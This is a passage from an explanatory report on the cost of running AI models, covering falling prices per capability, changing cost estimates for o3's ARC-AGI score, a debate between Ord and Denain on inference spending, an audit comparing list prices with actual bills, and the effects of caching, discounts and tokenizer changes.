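| Zhu | List price per token at fixed capability, all models | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Du | List price per token, economy tier | 1.9 times | 13 months |

The faster rates apply to buyers who keep switching to whichever model is cheapest for a given score. Zhu found that the price of an individual model fell by about 7% a year, so buyers who stay with one model save very little.

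### The best models cost more to run

In the same MIT data, the cost of running each of the three benchmarks on the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This range is rough because it is based on only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models that reason at greater length.

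They also estimated how much of the improvement in scores is associated with higher spending. On the price-performance frontier for GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year, compared with 0.68 when the cost of a run was held constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the progress, measured in logits, is therefore associated with higher spending.

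The share is smaller by other comparisons. The cost-adjusted rate of 0.68 a year is about a third lower than the 1.00 a year by which record-setting models improved. On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, holding cost constant reduces the rate of progress by only 15% to 20%. At one point, models that cost 10 cents to run on the mock AIME took only about three months to match the scores of $1 models. These correlations don't show how much a bigger budget alone would have achieved, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides cost.

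The average cost of a run across all models has stayed flat or increased. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench Verified, which is a lot for a university group comparing twenty of them. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish costs alongside scores. They also expect expensive runs to slow reinforcement learning, which requires many answers, and worry that only rich organisations will be able to use the best models.

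Ord thinks inference costs will be a lasting burden, because a developer can spread the cost of training over many users but has to pay for inference every time the model is used. Epoch AI agrees that inference is a cost per use but doubts that the burden will last, since the cost of any given capability soon falls. The MIT figures suggest both can be right, because a company that always wants the best model faces rising costs, while one content with last year's best can pay much less.

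### The lowest listed price

Gundlach and colleagues calculate what a run would have cost at the lowest published price, but few buyers pay exactly that. Some pay more because they want faster answers, have to repeat failed requests or prefer a host they trust. Others pay less through discounts the series leaves out. If discounts grew over the period, bills fell faster than the series shows.

With open-weight models, the score and the price may also come from different services. The cheapest host may serve a compressed copy that performs slightly worse than the one Epoch AI tested, in which case the recorded score would not be available at the recorded price.

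Serving costs are harder to estimate. For an open-weight model, the lowest price is a reasonable guide to the serving cost if hosts neither lose money nor earn much. For a closed model, a lower price could mean that the provider found a cheaper way to run it or accepted a smaller profit, and the series would look the same either way.

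## The changing price of o3's score on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, test a preview of its reasoning model o3 that was not for sale. The test produced one of the most quoted cost figures in AI. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few examples of a small coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%.

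ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the o3 preview scored 75.7% on 100 hidden tasks with six samples, or separate attempts, per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. News reports first put the cost of the larger run at about $3,000 a task and then at about $30,000. ARC Prize now lists it as $4,560. All three estimates use the same number of tokens and differ only in the assumed price per token.

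### Three prices for one run

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) preserves the original figures. The six-sample run on 400 public tasks cost $6,677. ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger run because OpenAI had not decided on pricing, and said only that it took about 172 times as much compute.

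The public run used 111 million tokens, which implies a price of about $60 per million, the same as OpenAI charged for output from its earlier model o1. At that price, the six-sample run on the hidden tasks cost about $20 a task. Multiplying that cost by 172 gives about $3,400, the figure that Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* attributes to ARC Prize.

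In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, to estimate o3's cost. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* quoted co-founder Mike Knoop calling o1-pro "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of how much compute o3 had used during the test. At the new price, the smaller run came to around $200 a task, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, and the larger one to about $34,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

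| Price applied | Per million tokens | Six samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's, December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro's, March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro's, December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The first two rows are partly reconstructed from the token counts. The $600 follows from a row in ARC Prize's table that still uses the March price. That row lists $167 a task for the six-sample run on the public tasks, which would be about $22 at the current price.

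The March figure was probably too high. OpenAI charged ten times as much per token for o1-pro as for o1, presumably because o1-pro did more computation per billed token. ARC Prize's token count for o3 already covered all 1,024 samples, so using o1-pro's price may have counted the extra computation twice. Using o3-pro's price may also double count, but the overestimate would be much smaller in dollars.

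None of the three estimates can be checked against a bill. The Decoder reported that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored only 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on ARC-AGI-1, the version of the benchmark used here. The estimates also don't show what the run cost OpenAI, because they are based on prices it charged customers for other models.

Gundlach and colleagues cited an old estimate of $3,000 in November 2025, when ARC Prize's own figure was still over ten times that. The larger run is also missing from the main chart on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to test.

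### The same score for two cents

In December 2025, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task. That is about 390 times cheaper than the o3 preview if the preview is costed at the $80 price, about 290 times cheaper at the o1 price, and about 2,900 times cheaper at the o1-pro price.

The lowest cost came seven months later. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), the small Chinese model of that name scored 89.0% at 2 cents a task on 31 July 2026. The cost had fallen 228,000-fold from $4,560 in just over 19 months, or about 2,100-fold a year. Measured from the other two starting prices, it fell about 1,800-fold and 7,400-fold a year.

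Even the lowest of these rates is far above Epoch AI's average of 13-fold a year across five benchmarks, mainly because the starting price was so high. The o3 preview used about 170 times as many tokens to score 87.5% as to score 75.7%. The lower score cost about $27 a task, and if 2 cents is the price of matching it, the price fell nearly 90-fold a year. That is a lower bound, because DeepSeek's model scored well above 75.7% and a cheaper setting might have been enough. Moving the threshold by 12 points therefore changes the yearly rate by a factor of up to 24.

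With only 100 tasks, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the o3 preview, GPT-5.2 Pro and the DeepSeek model could easily be equally good at these puzzles. Even so, DeepSeek's model doesn't count as a match at its next lower effort setting, where it scored 87.0%, half a point below the cutoff.

Later models have matched the score too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30 releases between June and November 2026 that scored at least 87.5%, and the best reached 98.5%. The list does not include costs, so some models released since July may be even cheaper.

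#### Cheaper tokens and fewer attempts

Dividing the cost per task by the price per token gives a rough token count. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. DeepSeek launched V4 Flash at $0.28 and kept that price for the July version (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| | o3 preview | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
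|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Score | 87.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Cost per task | $4,560 | $11.64 | $0.02 |
| Price per million output tokens | $80 (assumed) | $168 | $0.28 |
| Tokens per task | 57 million | about 69,000 | about 71,000 |

The last two token counts are slightly too high because they assume that the whole bill was for output. Rounding adds uncertainty for DeepSeek, since "2 cents" could mean 1.5 to 2.5 cents, which corresponds to 54,000 to 89,000 tokens.

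On these figures, the first year's saving came entirely from an approximately 820-fold fall in token use, as the price per token doubled. Between GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek's model, token use hardly changed and the price per token fell 600-fold. Over the whole period, token use fell about 800-fold and the price per token about 290-fold.

The two later models seem to save tokens by making fewer attempts, not by reasoning more briefly. The o3 preview used 57 million tokens across 1,024 samples, or about 56,000 tokens per sample. The later models each used close to that many for the entire task, which suggests they made roughly one attempt instead of a thousand.

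This split is less certain for GPT-5.2 Pro, which costs 12 times as much per token as the ordinary GPT-5.2. Part of that premium may pay for parallel attempts that OpenAI does not bill as separate tokens, in which case the token price includes some of the repeated work. Comparing the o3 preview with DeepSeek's model avoids most of this problem, because DeepSeek's token price is too low to cover much unbilled work.

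The fall in token prices has several possible causes. DeepSeek's model has only 13 billion active parameters, so each token takes little computation. Artificial Analysis found it much better than the previous V4 Flash at the same size and price, which suggests better training. But OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5.2 Pro's size or profit margin, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 600-fold difference has technical causes.

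#### Training for the test

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much it had helped. The o3 released later scored much lower, but this doesn't show how much the training helped, because the two models differed in other ways and the released one used far less compute.

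Work aimed at the benchmark can replace a lot of computation. By December 2024, a combination of many low-compute programs built for ARC Prize's public contest could score 81% on another hidden set of tasks. Those programs could do nothing else, while part of the o3 run's cost went toward getting a similar result from a general model.

Developers of later models have had more time and more reason to train them on such puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that the reasoning of leading models still depends on what their training covered, and that this has created new forms of contamination. Keeping the tasks hidden prevents models from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles.

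The same DeepSeek model provides a partial check. It solved about 95% of the 400 public tasks and 89.0% of the hidden ones. The o3 preview had a similar gap, 91.5% against 87.5%, so there is no sign that DeepSeek's model relied more on having seen the public tasks. DeepSeek's model also scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, so its ability is not limited to the older test. ARC Prize had expected the o3 preview to score under 30% on that set. But ARC-AGI-2 had been public for over a year by the time of DeepSeek's result, and practice on one version probably helps with the other.

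Unlike the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-3 requires agents to learn how unfamiliar interactive environments work. Claude Haiku 5.5 matches DeepSeek's model at 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but scores only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 scores 100%. Matching the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 at a low price is therefore weak evidence of general adaptability. The o3 preview might also have failed ARC-AGI-3, so these results don't show that the cheap models are worse than it.

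This evidence is not enough to quantify how much training for the benchmark contributed. Such training is not a third factor alongside the 800 and the 290. Those two factors would already include its effect, because a model trained for the benchmark needs fewer attempts and can be smaller.

### Ord and Denain on inference spending

Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagree about whether the cost of o3's record score when it was set matters more than the cost of the same score 19 months later. The original cost makes the run look like a warning, while the later cost makes it look like good news.

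*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift from spending more compute on training models to spending more on running them. In one example, reinforcement learning added only about 1% to a model's training cost but taught the model to make good use of a chain of thought about 30 times as long. Most of the improvement in its score came from the longer reasoning, which costs money on every request.

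Ord also thinks that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. He cites two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on the AIME mathematics contest. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is roughly half as steep, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If this pattern holds, developers will find it hard to avoid high running costs by training more.

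In a reply that Epoch AI published in February 2026, Denain accepts much of this and agrees that spending more on inference is often more efficient for a task a model can already solve. Reinforcement learning does enable models to solve new tasks, but largely by letting them work productively for longer, so the first solutions are expensive.

Denain's main objection is that costs don't stay high. Ord's analysis of how agents' costs have grown with the length of their tasks includes only models that were the best available at release, not the cheaper ones that follow. Denain's example is FrontierMath, where eight months later GPT-5.2 at low effort matched the score of o4-mini at high effort for about a third of the cost. Denain attributes the general fall in costs, of 5 to 10 times a year, to smaller models, more concise reasoning, better serving software and cheaper chips.

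Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes are based on only a few points. Better methods could also change the slopes. One study found that an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a common one, though at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the training cost.

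Denain adds that Ord may even underestimate the returns to inference, because the estimates mostly ignore other ways of spending compute, such as taking the best of many answers. The o3 preview is weak evidence for that method, since increasing the samples from 6 to 1,024 removed only about half of its remaining errors.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different prices. Users care about how long a new ability takes to become cheaper than human labour. If the cost of any given ability falls tenfold a year, an ability that first appears at 10 times the human cost becomes competitive after one year. If next year's new ability appears at 100 times the human cost, it takes two years, and the one after that, at 1,000 times, takes three. In this example, costs fall as fast as Denain says, yet each new ability takes a year longer than the last to become worth using, which is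 close to what Ord fears. If new abilities always appeared at 10 times the human cost, the delay would stay at one year.

A test of the dispute would therefore record the ratio of AI cost to human cost when AI first completes a task, and how long AI then takes to become cheaper than people. Starting ratios and delays that grow with each generation would support Ord, while steady or shrinking delays would support Denain. The MIT finding that the best models cost 3 to 18 times more to run each year fits Ord's concern, but it does not compare that cost with human pay.

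ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a task, so the o3 preview's score of 87.5% cost about 900 times as much as human work. If the price of that score had fallen at Denain's rate of 5 to 10 times a year, it would have taken three to just over four years to reach the human price. It took at most 19 months, and DeepSeek's model then cost about a 250th of the human price. This favours Denain, but the o3 preview was an unreleased model run a thousand times per task, so its price was unusually easy to reduce. The puzzles are also short, whereas Ord is concerned with work that takes people hours or days. Denain concedes that such work often requires more steps however well the model is trained.

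## An audit of eight reasoning models, list price against the bill

Models on sale, unlike the o3 preview, have a public price per token, but buyers can't look up how many tokens a model will use. In February and March 2026, Chen and colleagues put 11,872 questions to eight models from five companies and calculated what each model's answers cost. The questions came from nine benchmarks, including AIME, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

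The study defines a model's list price as the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens. The bill is what a task costs at these prices. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) calculated bills the same way in a smaller test and found that they matched the change in the account balance to the cent.

| Model | List price | Thinking tokens | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
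| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | 17 million | $23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | 23 million | $53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | 209 million | $643 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | 92 million | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | almost none | $37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | 92 million | $1,169 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | 34 million | $527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | 24 million | $768 |

Comparing each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models on nine tasks gives 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price had the higher bill. The share ranged from 10.7% on a set of open-ended chat requests to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro.

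### Gemini 3 Flash against GPT-5.2

Gemini 3 Flash has a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's, yet its total bill was 22% higher. Thinking tokens accounted for $626 of Flash's $643 bill (208.7 million tokens at $3 per million). Claude Opus 4.6 used 24.2 million thinking tokens on the same questions, so it cost 19% more than Flash despite a list price almost nine times as high.

GPT-5.2 charges $14 per million output tokens, about 4.7 times Flash's rate. When thinking makes up most of the bill, Flash therefore stays cheaper until it uses about 4.7 times as many tokens. Whether it does so depends on the task:

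| Task | Flash's thinking tokens, as a multiple of GPT-5.2's | GPT-5.2's bill | Flash's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.1 | $69 | $16 |
| AIME | 2.6 | $6 | $3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.3 | $253 | $176 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.2 | $9 | $11 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16 | $51 | $163 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40 | $35 | $219 |
| All nine tasks | 6.1 | $527 | $643 |

Flash was cheaper than GPT-5.2 on five of the nine tasks. Its higher total comes from MMLU-Pro, which supplied a quarter of the questions. Without that benchmark, Flash would have cost 14% less, so the 22% figure depends on this mix of questions. Flash used about 23,800 thinking tokens per question on MMLU-Pro and 16,600 on AIME, although most MMLU-Pro questions are easier. It may have repeated some of its reasoning without making progress.

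Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an AIME question about the odds of winning a lottery. GPT-5.2 and Flash both answered it correctly, using the same method and visible answers of similar length. But GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Flash used 11,749, about 25 times as many, so GPT-5.2's answer cost 1.4 cents and Flash's cost 3.7 cents. The example is unusual, because Flash cost half as much as GPT-5.2 across AIME as a whole. GPT-5.2 averaged about 6,500 thinking tokens per AIME problem, so this one must have been unusually easy for it.

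### Setting the cost of thinking to zero

To test whether thinking tokens cause the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill with those tokens free. They measured how well the ranking by list price agreed with the ranking by bill using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Average agreement rose from 0.563 to 0.873, and the number of reversals per task fell by 70%, from 6.1 to 1.8. These are two forms of the same result, because with 28 pairs:

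tau = 1 − 2 × reversals ÷ 28

The test identifies which part of the bill changes the ranking, but not what the models would cost with thinking turned off. They would probably then write more of their working in the visible answer, at the same price per token, and get more questions wrong.

### Which reversals matter to a buyer

In the largest reversal, Flash has a lower list price than Claude Haiku 4.5 but cost 28 times as much to run on MMLU-Pro ($219 against $7.84). Chen and colleagues ran Haiku with its extended thinking switched off, so this compares a model that reasons at length with one that hardly reasons. When both models reason, the largest reversal in the published costs is 8.9-fold, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA.

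Haiku appears in 25 of the 55 reversals, and leaving it out lowers the reversal rate from 21.8% to 16%. Another 16 reversals come from two pairs with nearly equal list prices: Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with Kimi K2.5, whose list prices differ by 10 cents, a gap few buyers would expect to predict their bill. Without Haiku and those two pairs, 14 reversals remain in 171 comparisons, or 8%, and 12 of them involve a Google model. When list prices clearly differed, they usually ranked the models correctly, but when they didn't, the error could be severalfold.

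Adding the input and output prices is a crude way to define a list price, because buyers rarely send and receive equal amounts of text. But the blend of three input tokens to one output token ranks the eight models in the same order and gives the same 55 reversals. GPT-5.2 has a lower list price than Gemini 3.1 Pro only for buyers who send more than eight input tokens per output token. Agents can easily exceed that ratio, since they reread long files and their own earlier steps. On Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, the model's input tokens outnumber its output tokens by about 31 to 1.

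The choice of reasoning settings matters more. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at high effort and GPT-5 Mini at medium, while the Google, Kimi and MiniMax models always use reasoning and don't offer this setting. Other settings could have changed the ranking. For example, GPT-6 Astra costs $1.42 per task at its lowest effort and $6.24 at its highest, at the same list price. Its score on Artificial Analysis' index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, rises from 43 to 57 between those settings.

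Even requests that should be equivalent can differ in cost. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 5 uses high effort by default. Moon gave the model 30 AIME problems, five times each with high effort requested explicitly and five times each with the setting left out. Calls cost 8.0 cents on average with the explicit request and 7.0 cents without it. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 2.0 cents, and Moon detected no difference in accuracy. The setting may have an undocumented effect, but the explicit request always went first in the queue, so the order of the calls could have contributed to the difference.

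### Predicting a bill

Chen and colleagues sent 60 AIME problems to three of the models five more times and compared the thinking tokens across all six runs. For one problem, GPT-5 Mini's longest run used 9.7 times as many thinking tokens as its shortest. Across runs of the same problem, the standard deviation in thinking tokens averaged 38% of the mean for GPT-5 Mini, 24% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3 Flash. This variation cannot be predicted from the problem alone, because the problem is the same each time.

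Cost differences between questions are also hard to predict. A question's length barely helped predict its cost. Averaging the costs of the five most similar past questions worked better, but it reduced the typical error by only 23% compared with always guessing the model's average. For GPT-5.2, the remaining error was about 4.6 cents per question, slightly more than the average cost of a question.

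Large workloads are more predictable because random differences partly cancel out. If the cost of each question varies independently by 38% between runs, this makes the total for 1,000 questions vary by only about 1.2%. A buyer can therefore estimate a monthly bill by running a sample of real requests, provided the sample is big enough to include the rare expensive ones. In Moon's test of Claude Fable 5 on 30 problems, the median call cost 10 cents, while the most expensive cost $1.99 and made up 31% of the total. The 95% interval for the average cost was 11 to 37 cents.

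### Agents take turns as well as tokens

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues released a revision of the study covering 12 tasks, including some for agents. The share of reversals rose to 32%. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but its bill across all the tasks was 38% higher. Chen and colleagues attribute the cost differences mainly to thinking tokens and to the number of turns (exchanges with the environment), which varied up to tenfold between models on the same task. An agent usually resends its instructions and work history with every turn, so extra turns add input tokens as well as output tokens.

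But token use does not always differ much between models. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested five models on one software task, using seven programs to connect the models to their tools. For four of the five, the median completed run used between 75,000 and 84,000 tokens. The cost still ranged from 0.85 to 9.2 cents, an elevenfold gap that came almost entirely from the price per token. List prices are a good guide when the task largely determines how much text a model must process. This was only one task, though, so the result is little evidence of how common such tasks are.

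### Cost per solved task

Chen and colleagues compare the cost of attempting the same questions, without asking how many the models got right. Dividing by the success rate, as the cost-of-pass does, corrects for this and can reverse a ranking. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, an attempt cost $0.51 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.63 with Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all three trials, which Gemini did on 55.9% of tasks and Opus on 70.8%. The cost per solved task was therefore:

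Gemini 3.1 Pro: 3 × $0.51 ÷ 0.559 = $2.74

Claude Opus 4.6: 3 × $0.63 ÷ 0.708 = $2.67

Gemini was 19% cheaper per attempt but about 3% more expensive per solved task. Gemini 3 Flash did far better here than in the price audit, at 31 cents per solved task, compared with $2.69 for GPT-5.4. A buyer who chose GPT-5.4 over Flash because of Flash's MMLU-Pro bill would have paid almost nine times as much per solved task.

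Dividing the cost of an attempt by an average success rate can mislead a buyer who plans to retry failed tasks. Erol and colleagues define the cost of a correct answer for a single problem and assume that attempts are independent. But an average of 60% over a benchmark need not mean that each task has a 60% chance of success. Suppose a model always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40. Each attempt costs 10 cents, and the buyer gives up on a task after five failures.

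| | Independent failures | Same 40 tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved out of 100 | about 99 | 60 |
| Total spent | about $16.50 | $26.00 |
| Cost per solved task | 17 cents | 43 cents |

Dividing 10 cents by the 60% success rate gives 17 cents in both cases. This is right for a buyer who runs each task once and divides the bill by the number of successes. If the same tasks always fail, it is too low by a factor of 2.6 for a buyer who keeps retrying, and it does not show that 40 tasks would stay unsolved after any number of retries. Erol and colleagues set the cost to infinity for a problem that a model can never solve.

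Real failures seem to lie between these extremes. At the default setting, Sonnet 5 answered 137 of Moon's 150 calls correctly, or 91%. Moon's 95% interval, which accounts for repeated calls on the same problem, is 81% to 99%. If all 150 calls had been independent, the interval would have been about half as wide. Most of the 13 failures must therefore have been on a few hard problems, where another attempt would probably have failed too.

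### Changes to the tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. When a company replaces a model's tokenizer, the same text can become more tokens, which raises the bill even if the list price stays the same. Anthropic changed the tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and the investor Tunguz quotes a measurement in which the same text became 1.46 times as many tokens. At that ratio, text that used to cost $5 to send would cost $7.30.

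This is a single measurement, and the ratio probably varies with the kind of text. The total bill could also rise by less than 46% if the new model reasons more briefly. But a series of prices per million tokens would show no change, because it treats a token as a fixed amount of text. Comparisons of token counts between companies have the same weakness. Different tokenizers could explain some of the gap between Flash's 208.7 million thinking tokens and Opus 4.6's 24.2 million, but hardly all of a nearly ninefold difference.

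### What Artificial Analysis pays per task

The cost of running a mixed set of tests reflects differences in both tokenizers and token use. Artificial Analysis has reported an average cost per task for its Intelligence Index since June 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index now combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis divides each benchmark's cost by its number of tasks, then averages the results with the weights it uses for scores. The calculation uses providers' reported token counts and includes the lower price of cached input.

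Costs from different versions of the index are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $3.26 per task in September and $6.24 under version 5, although its list price had not changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, adding or upgrading five benchmarks and removing three. Tracking the cost of a fixed score requires running the old and new models on the same version.

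| Index version | Score | Model | List price, input and output | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 53 | GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $3.26 |
| 4.3 | 53 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10, $50 | $7.63 |
| 5 | 57 | GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $6.24 |
| 5 | 57 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2, $10 | about $0.94 |

Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same score and list price, but Fable cost 2.3 times as much to run. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable generated 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000. Fable's price for cached input was even lower than Astra's, at 25 cents per million tokens compared with $1.

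Reversals also occur between models from the same company. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task at its standard price of $3 and $15, about 15% more than Claude Opus 4.8, which is priced at $5 and $25 and scored higher. At its introductory price, which was a third lower, Sonnet 5 cost less per task than Opus 4.8.

A new model's list price can overstate or understate the increase in cost per task. Astra's list price was 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it cost only about 60% more per task because it used fewer tokens. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's input and output prices and cut the price of cached input by 75%, yet Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost 20% more per task because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

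The last row of the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts GPT-6.2 Sol level with Astra, eleven weeks after Astra's release, at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's list price is a fifth of Astra's, so it probably also used somewhat fewer tokens. As with the o3 preview, the saving depends on the score chosen as the threshold, because Astra's last few points were expensive. Artificial Analysis gives Astra a score of 55 at high effort, two settings below the maximum, with fewer than half the output tokens it used at the maximum.

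## What customers pay after discounts, caching and subscriptions

Discounts can reduce the price customers pay to a small fraction of the list price. In April 2026, businesses paid an average of 62 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The average comes from *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* by Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending.

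### One agent session, with and without caching

Caching saves customers a lot of money when they run agents, because agents resend the same text with every turn. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Writing text to a cache that lasts five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it costs $0.20 per million.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and works for 20 turns. On each turn it writes 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens of tool results, so the text it sends grows by 2,000 tokens. Over the session it sends 580,000 tokens and writes 20,000, or 29 input tokens for each output token. This is close to the ratio that Artificial Analysis recorded for GPT-6 Astra.

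| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 48,000 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| Repeated input | 532,000 | $2.13 | $0.11 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Total | 600,000 | $2.72 | $0.75 |
| Average per million tokens | | $4.53 | $1.24 |

Caching cuts the session's cost by a factor of 3.6. The usual blend of three input tokens to one output token would imply a price of $8 per million tokens, more than six times what this buyer pays with caching.

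Caching saves less on other workloads. In Anthropic's example, with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, it lowers the token bill by only 30%, even though the example leaves out the charge for writing to the cache. Savings also shrink if the 20-turn agent waits more than five minutes for someone's approval halfway through, because the cache expires and the next turn has to write the whole history again. This adds about 13 cents, or 18%.

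Providers can also cut the price of cached input without changing the standard input and output prices that most series record. Anthropic lists both Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but reading a million cached tokens costs 20 cents with Sonnet 5 and 10 cents with Sonnet 5.5. The same 20-turn session would cost 12% less with Sonnet 5.5, but a series of standard list prices would show no change.

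### Batches, contracts, resale and free use

Anthropic halves its prices for requests that it can process later in a batch, and this discount combines with caching. Batch processing suits jobs like sorting a million documents overnight. It is little use to an agent that needs the result of one turn before starting the next, and Anthropic doesn't offer the discount for the agent sessions it hosts.

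Large customers can negotiate further discounts case by case. The public can't see these discounts, even where the billing unit has a fixed price. When a customer buys Claude from Anthropic through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace, Anthropic applies the discount first and then converts the bill into units of 1 cent each. A customer with a larger discount is therefore charged for fewer units for the same usage, while the price per unit stays the same.

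Resale through cloud companies changes the price of closed models very little. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that sellers of the same closed model charged nearly identical prices, while prices for the same open-weight model varied widely.

Some buyers pay more than the list price. Amazon and Google charge 10% more when a customer chooses the region where its Claude requests are processed, and Anthropic charges double for a faster version of Opus 5.5. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers, charged a 5.5% fee on credit purchases in late 2025. On its own platform, Anthropic also charges $10 per thousand web searches on top of the per-token price.

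Some tokens are free. Anthropic has a free chat plan, though no free tier for developers, and OpenRouter offers some models free, with usage limits. An average that includes free tokens measures the provider's revenue per token. Measuring the price for paying customers requires excluding those tokens, as Demirer and colleagues did where they could.

### The Sonnet 5 increase that never happened

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 at $2 for input and $10 for output, and announced that the price would rise to $3 and $15 on 1 September. On 10 August, it made the lower price permanent.

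A price series that recorded $3 from the start, on the grounds that the $2 price was a temporary promotion, would be 50% too high throughout. One that recorded $2 for the summer and the scheduled $3 from September would show a 50% rise, then a fall of a third when Sonnet 5.5 arrived at $2, although neither change took place.

At the price customers paid, Sonnet 5 was about 23% cheaper per task than Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found Sonnet 5 more expensive per task because it used the announced price, which never took effect.

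The saving over Sonnet 4.6, which cost $3 and $15, is smaller than even the correct price suggests. Sonnet 5's tokenizer turns the same text into about 30% more tokens, as Willison noted at the launch. Text that cost $3 to send to the old model costs about $2.60 with the new one, so the saving is 13% rather than a third. At the announced price, it would have cost $3.90.

The safest rule is to record a price only for the days on which buyers could pay it, and to save a copy of the page. Anthropic has since changed the prices in its launch post, so the $3 price now appears only in a note about the edit. Similarly, Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in August at 75 cents for input, with a rise to $1.50 due on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

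### A $200 plan and $14,000 of tokens

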